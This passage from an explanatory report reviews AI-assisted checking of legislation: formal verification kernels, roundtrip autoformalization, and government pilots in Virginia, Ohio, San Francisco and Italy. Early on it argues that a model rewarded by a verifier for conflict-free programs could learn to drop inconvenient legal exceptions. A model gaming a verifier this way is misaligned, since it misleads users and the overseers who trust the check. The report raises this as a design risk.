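Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a stricter division of labour between a language model and a small separate program, the kernel. The model translates the law into a formal language that extends Catala, and the kernel checks the result. The model can't influence the kernel. The kernel checks that each operation makes sense (a program may not add a date to a sum of money, for example) and that every input produces a result. It can also prove that a stated property always holds. To prove that nobody owes a negative amount of tax, for example, it has a solver search for a case with negative tax. If the solver proves there is none, the property holds for every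 taxpayer.

The kernel guarantees that the program's results follow from the rules as encoded, but not that the encoded rules match the law. Heydari and Leowald call this difference the specification gap. In one of their examples, German law extends a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday to the next working day. The kernel would prove that no deadline falls before the event that triggers it, or before the date calculated without the extension. A program that left out public holidays would satisfy both conditions and still give some people the wrong date.

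The language is based on Catala, which handles conflicts better than the Taiwanese system. If two exceptions apply to the same facts, the program returns a conflict error, and if no rule applies, it returns an "empty" error. Heydari and Leowald interpret the first error as a sign of an ambiguity in the statute and the second as a sign of a gap, both of which people would have to resolve.

However, Heydari and Leowald also want to train models with the kernel's verdicts as a reward, and one of the things the kernel can check is that a program is free of conflicts. A model trained this way could learn to leave out an exception that causes a conflict. They argue that nobody can game this reward because the kernel never certifies an invalid program, but a valid program can still omit part of the law. They would also reward programs whose structure follows the statute's, which should reduce the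 risk. The design is a proposal that they haven't yet compared with other systems. Part of their evidence that models can do the translation is that 79 of 89 programs from Lorenzo and colleagues were valid, but that result measures only whether the programs were grammatical.

### Checks on the translation itself

A translation can be checked without a correct version to compare it with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a rule into formulas, translate these back into English, and then translate that English into formulas again. Z3 searches for a situation in which the two sets of formulas give different results. If there is none, the two sets are equivalent.

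Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 227 rules from Texas's transportation and wildlife codes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, the two sets of formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the code. When they disagreed, the model identified the step that had probably gone wrong and redid it, up to three times, which raised agreement to 79% to 86%. Agreement was highest, at 91% and 95%, when GPT-5.2 translated and Claude identified the faulty step. The hardest rules had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on something else.

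The two translations can agree and still both be wrong. If the first drops a condition, the English version won't contain it, so the second translation will leave it out too. A separate program compared the English versions with the original rules and flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed the check and 29% of those that had failed. These figures are rough because the program also makes mistakes.

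Several encodings made independently from the original text would reveal a dropped condition unless every encoder dropped it. Heydari and Leowald cite a study outside law that cross-checked redundant encodings and reached 99% soundness, meaning it almost never accepted an invalid conclusion. Disagreement between encodings can also be informative. If one encoder gave the couple in section 121 separate limits and another gave them a joint one, the solver would find exactly the couples that Lawsky's program found. A loop that repaired every disagreement would remove this evidence, so a lawyer should look at them first.

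Test cases with known answers are another way to check a translation. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025) uses SARA, a collection of tax statutes and cases with a Prolog translation that solves every case, so researchers can compare a new encoding's answers with the correct ones. But reference answers can also contain mistakes. Han and colleagues sampled 50 lines from the tax programs by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove each equivalent to a reference program. They succeeded for 43. The model was wrong in six of the others, and the reference was wrong in one because it gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions give $200,000.

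Testing an encoding against known answers can also hide a conflict. The Treasury's regulation gives a limit of $375,000 for the couple in Lawsky's example. Anyone who used that figure as a test would reject an encoding that also produced $250,000, and might remove the reading that gives the lower figure. Cases with the same answer on every reading are safer tests. For example, a couple who both meet the two-year requirements can exclude $500,000 on either reading of section 121.

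## Governments that have tried AI review of their rules

Researchers chose the texts for most of the tests described so far. Several governments have also used software to review their own rules, and some have deleted rules afterwards. They usually publish how many words or rules they cut, but those counts don't show how many conflicts the software found or how often it was wrong.

### Virginia's pilot

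In 2022 Governor Glenn Youngkin told Virginia's agencies to cut the requirements in their regulations by a quarter and created an Office of Regulatory Management to oversee the work. The office counted every "shall" or "must" that binds somebody, 335,511 in all. Agencies then reviewed their rules mostly by hand for three years.

In July 2025, the Office of the Governor of Virginia announced in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* that an AI tool would scan every state regulation and guidance document. It would flag regulations that contradict their statute, redundancies, and wording that agencies could shorten. Vulcan Technologies, which supplied the tool, had incorporated in April and won the contract in May, according to Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations*. The three-month contract cost $150,000, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to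 AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations*.

Bull, the office's former director, explains in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that the tool compared each regulation with the statute it cites and sorted requirements into those the statute dictates and those the agency chose. Such a tool can also flag a requirement that contradicts the statute, for example a $200 fee where the statute authorizes only $100. As in China's filing and review, the statute ranks higher, so the agency knows to change the regulation.

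The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) gives the totals as of January 16, 2026, the day before Youngkin's term ended. The table compares them with the figures in the July announcement.

| | July 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements cut | 26.8% | 35.7% | 8.9 points |
| Words of guidance cut | 47.9% | 49.7% | 1.8 points |

The tool suggested shortening most guidance documents by 10% to 50%, but the reduction came "almost exclusively" from deleting whole documents. Many agencies ran out of time to act on the tool's suggestions.

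The share for regulations is harder to work out. Agencies cut about 30,000 requirements between July and January, but the office doesn't separate the cuts the tool suggested from the ones agencies had already planned. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) credits manual review with the whole 35%, which can't be right if the figure was 26.8% in July.

The totals also depend heavily on how the office counted. The housing and transport departments account for 77% of the requirements cut. Most of the housing department's share comes from a calculation it made in September 2024, before Vulcan existed. The department estimated that changes to the building code saved $24,102 on a new house, divided that by the $93,870 that regulation supposedly adds to the price, and claimed a 25.7% reduction. Cary Coglianese, who directs a programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told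 VPM News that totals like these can exaggerate deregulation, because the deleted pages may be ones "that nobody reads anymore".

Virginia does not appear to have published an error rate for the tool or a count of the contradictions it found. The $200 fee is only an illustration, as is a similar example that Vulcan co-founder Tanner Jones gave Route Fifty. The office identifies one source of false alarms. Virginia's regulations often cite only some of the statutes that authorize them and almost never cite federal law, so a tool that read only the cited statutes could miss a law that resolves an apparent contradiction.

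Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, has focused the state's AI policy more on risk. *Executive Order 22* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026) creates a task force on the dangers of AI. It also rescinds Executive Order 30, under which the pilot began, though some of that order's standards remain until the state replaces them, according to *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (All Virginia News, 2026). It is unclear whether agencies still have to use AI when they review their rules every four years, as Executive Order 51 required.

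### Ohio and the federal agencies

Ohio used RegExplorer, a program from the consulting firm Deloitte that groups similar sections and traces citations. The state says it has removed more than 2 million words and about 930 rules. Ho and colleagues found that 517 of those rules governed discontinued instant lottery games and 179 were duplicative horse-racing rules, together three-quarters of the total. The Lottery Commission, which presumably knew which games it had stopped selling, helped identify the old ones. These rules were obsolete or overlapping, and Ohio did not present them as contradictions.

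The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the same program over its regulations in 2019, found nearly 300 broken citations, and published corrections the next year. This is the best-documented federal result, though broken citations are among the easiest mistakes for software to find.

A later federal attempt went worse. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, proposed using AI to scan about 200,000 federal rules and flag half of them for elimination. An employee at the housing department, which tried the tool, told the Washington Post that it had misread some wording and wrongly marked it as going beyond the statute. Nobody has published how often the tool made this mistake.

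### Measuring a checker against a list made by people

The best evidence on error rates comes from the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which Stanford University's RegLab developed. STARA searches a legal code for every provision that fits a description, such as all duties to file a report. It doesn't look for conflicts, but a search for conflicts has to begin with this step. The program supplements each provision with the definitions, cross-references and parent sections it depends on, and a language model then decides whether the provision fits the description.

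Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested STARA against a survey of state unemployment insurance laws that US Labor Department lawyers compile each year, which takes them over six months. On 181 of 1,647 questions about whether a state has a certain rule, STARA's answer was yes and the lawyers' was no. The researchers read the statutes behind all 181 and found that in 135, or 75%, the law existed and the lawyers had missed it. For instance, the survey listed financial hardship as California's only ground for letting people keep overpaid benefits, but the state's statute also allows it when the person was not at fault and recovering the money would be unfair.

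Correcting the lawyers' survey raised STARA's precision from 76% to 94% and its accuracy from 83% to 92%, even though its answers did not change. The published percentages imply that the survey's recall was at most about 85%, slightly below STARA's 89%.

Measuring a conflict checker against a list that people compiled has the same problem. Any real conflict that the checker finds but the list omits counts as a false alarm, so the checker's precision looks too low. Its recall can look too high, because conflicts that both missed aren't counted. Afane and colleagues did not recheck the questions on which STARA and the lawyers both answered no, so even the corrected figures may be too favourable.

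A reviewer could estimate how many conflicts were missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged pairs, but the sample would have to be very large. If the AI Act and the GDPR had 20 conflicts among their 11,187 pairs of articles, a sample of 500 pairs would contain fewer than one conflict on average.

The correction was also one-sided. The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, rechecked all of its apparent false positives but only a sample of those from two commercial tools. In the sample, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false positives were valid laws, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. The commercial tools' published accuracy, 64% and 58%, is therefore somewhat too low, though a full recheck probably wouldn't have raised it to STARA's level.

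Many of STARA's remaining mistakes involved expired rules that are still in the code. Michigan's statute, for example, still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. A conflict checker that ignored dates could report the old formula and its replacement as a contradiction. STARA also missed some laws because a keyword filter, used to save computing time, had removed provisions with unusual wording.

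### San Francisco's 362-page ordinance

San Francisco's City Attorney first tried using STARA to count the city's commissions, a number nobody at City Hall knew. The program found all 113 that the office had listed and more than 30 others.

The office then used it to find every requirement in city law for departments to write a report. According to Ho and colleagues, the search returned 528, and the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, could amend 488 of them. Attorneys asked the responsible departments about each one. Some departments learned of duties they hadn't known they had, and others defended reports that looked obsolete. The Planning Department said that about half of its recurring reports were never written and that nobody had complained. One report it did write overstated evictions by 1,600, about 40%, and the error went unnoticed.

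The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* announced the resulting ordinance, which would delete or merge 174 reports. Finding the reports and drafting the ordinance took about two months, and passing it took another thirteen. Mission Local (2026) reports that the supervisors approved it by 7 votes to 4 in July 2026, after the board's clerk and several supervisors complained that they couldn't make sense of all 362 pages. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to understand the changes.

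Supervisors also objected to particular cuts. The ordinance reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from every year to every five years. Before the vote, the board restored some reports, including those on sexual harassment and domestic violence data. Ho and colleagues write that the final law deleted or merged 174 reports, but that was the number first proposed, so the true figure is probably a little lower.

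The supervisors' objections point to a weakness in how the city chose which reports to drop. The departments that had to write the reports proposed the cuts, and attorneys checked whether they were legal. Departments know which reports take up their time, but however accurate STARA is, they are poor judges of whether outsiders need those reports.

### Scoring Italian bills

Italian researchers have tried to warn legislators that a bill might be unconstitutional before it becomes law. For *Unconstitutionality Prevention in Bills*, Corazza, Bresciani and colleagues collected 3,710 bills from the Chamber of Deputies, 9,095 laws and 2,979 judgments of the Constitutional Court. In 2024, the Court found a law unconstitutional in 132 of its 417 decisions.

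Their program finds the ten judgments most similar to a bill and calculates the share that struck a law down, weighted by similarity. If six judgments with a similarity of 0.8 each struck a law down and four with a similarity of 0.6 each upheld one, the bill's score is 4.8 / (4.8 + 2.4), or about 0.67.

A bill written to comply with a ruling may resemble that ruling as closely as a bill that repeats the original fault, so both could score high. The researchers write that they kept only judgments with at least one finding of unconstitutionality, but that would give every bill a score of 1. They probably meant judgments that ruled either way on constitutionality.

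They tested only the search for judgments, not the score. A constitutional lawyer chose ten bills and listed the most important precedents for each. Two of the program's three ways of measuring similarity found none of these precedents. The third, which compares a bill's articles with the Court's own summaries of its judgments, had a recall of 51% in its first ten results and 31% in its first five. It often missed the most recent judgments, which matter most because the Court's views change. It found nothing relevant for two bills that made small changes to technical laws.

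Corazza and colleagues didn't calculate precision because they had no complete list of relevant judgments. The program returned some judgments that the lawyer had left out but later accepted as relevant, much as STARA did with the Labor Department's survey. The program is not yet an official tool, and the researchers plan a trial with the Chamber's legal experts.

### Biased review or no review

Some critics worry that a tool sold for deregulation will label duplicate rules as contradictions, because a contradiction sounds like something a government has to fix. Buyers and sellers of these tools give some grounds for that worry. Jones told VPM News that AI can "supplant the unelected administrative state". Ho and colleagues cite a report that DOGE's pitch to the housing department came with explicit instructions to favour rescinding rules. Bull expects the teams that check the output to become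 much smaller, which would leave fewer people to catch such errors.

A target for cutting rules biases a review even if the software is neutral. Suppose a statute requires a $300 fee and the regulation sets it at $200. The low fee contradicts the statute as much as an excessive one would, but correcting it makes the rule stricter and removes no requirement. Closing a gap usually takes a new rule, which counts against the target. Deleting a duplicate counts fully toward the target, though it can do harm. If a state removes a rule that copies a federal one, everyone's duties stay the same, but state inspectors may lose the power to enforce them.

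None of this proves that the tools mislabel duplicates. Without a published list of flags from Virginia or the housing department, outsiders can't check.

Supporters reply that without AI, rules would often go unreviewed. Virginia law already required agencies to review every regulation every four years, but the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management says they often skipped these reviews or approved their rules without real analysis. New York's law revision commission has had no state funding since 2016. In the 1980s, the US Justice Department spent two years trying to count the crimes defined in federal law, then gave up. San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, said his office would never have undertaken its project without STARA.

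This argument best supports using AI to search rules. It is a weaker defence of any particular tool, because governments do review rules by hand when somebody forces them to. Virginia's agencies had passed their 25% target before the AI pilot could have contributed much. Idaho cut or simplified 40% of its regulations in six months in 2019, after its legislature failed to renew the whole code. Virginia's agencies also found that people still need time to decide what to do with the software's findings.

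Governments could address much of the worry about bias with little extra work. Virginia's agencies already had to read the tool's reports to decide which suggestions to adopt. If they had also recorded whether each flag was a contradiction, an overlap or a mistake, the state could have published the tool's precision.
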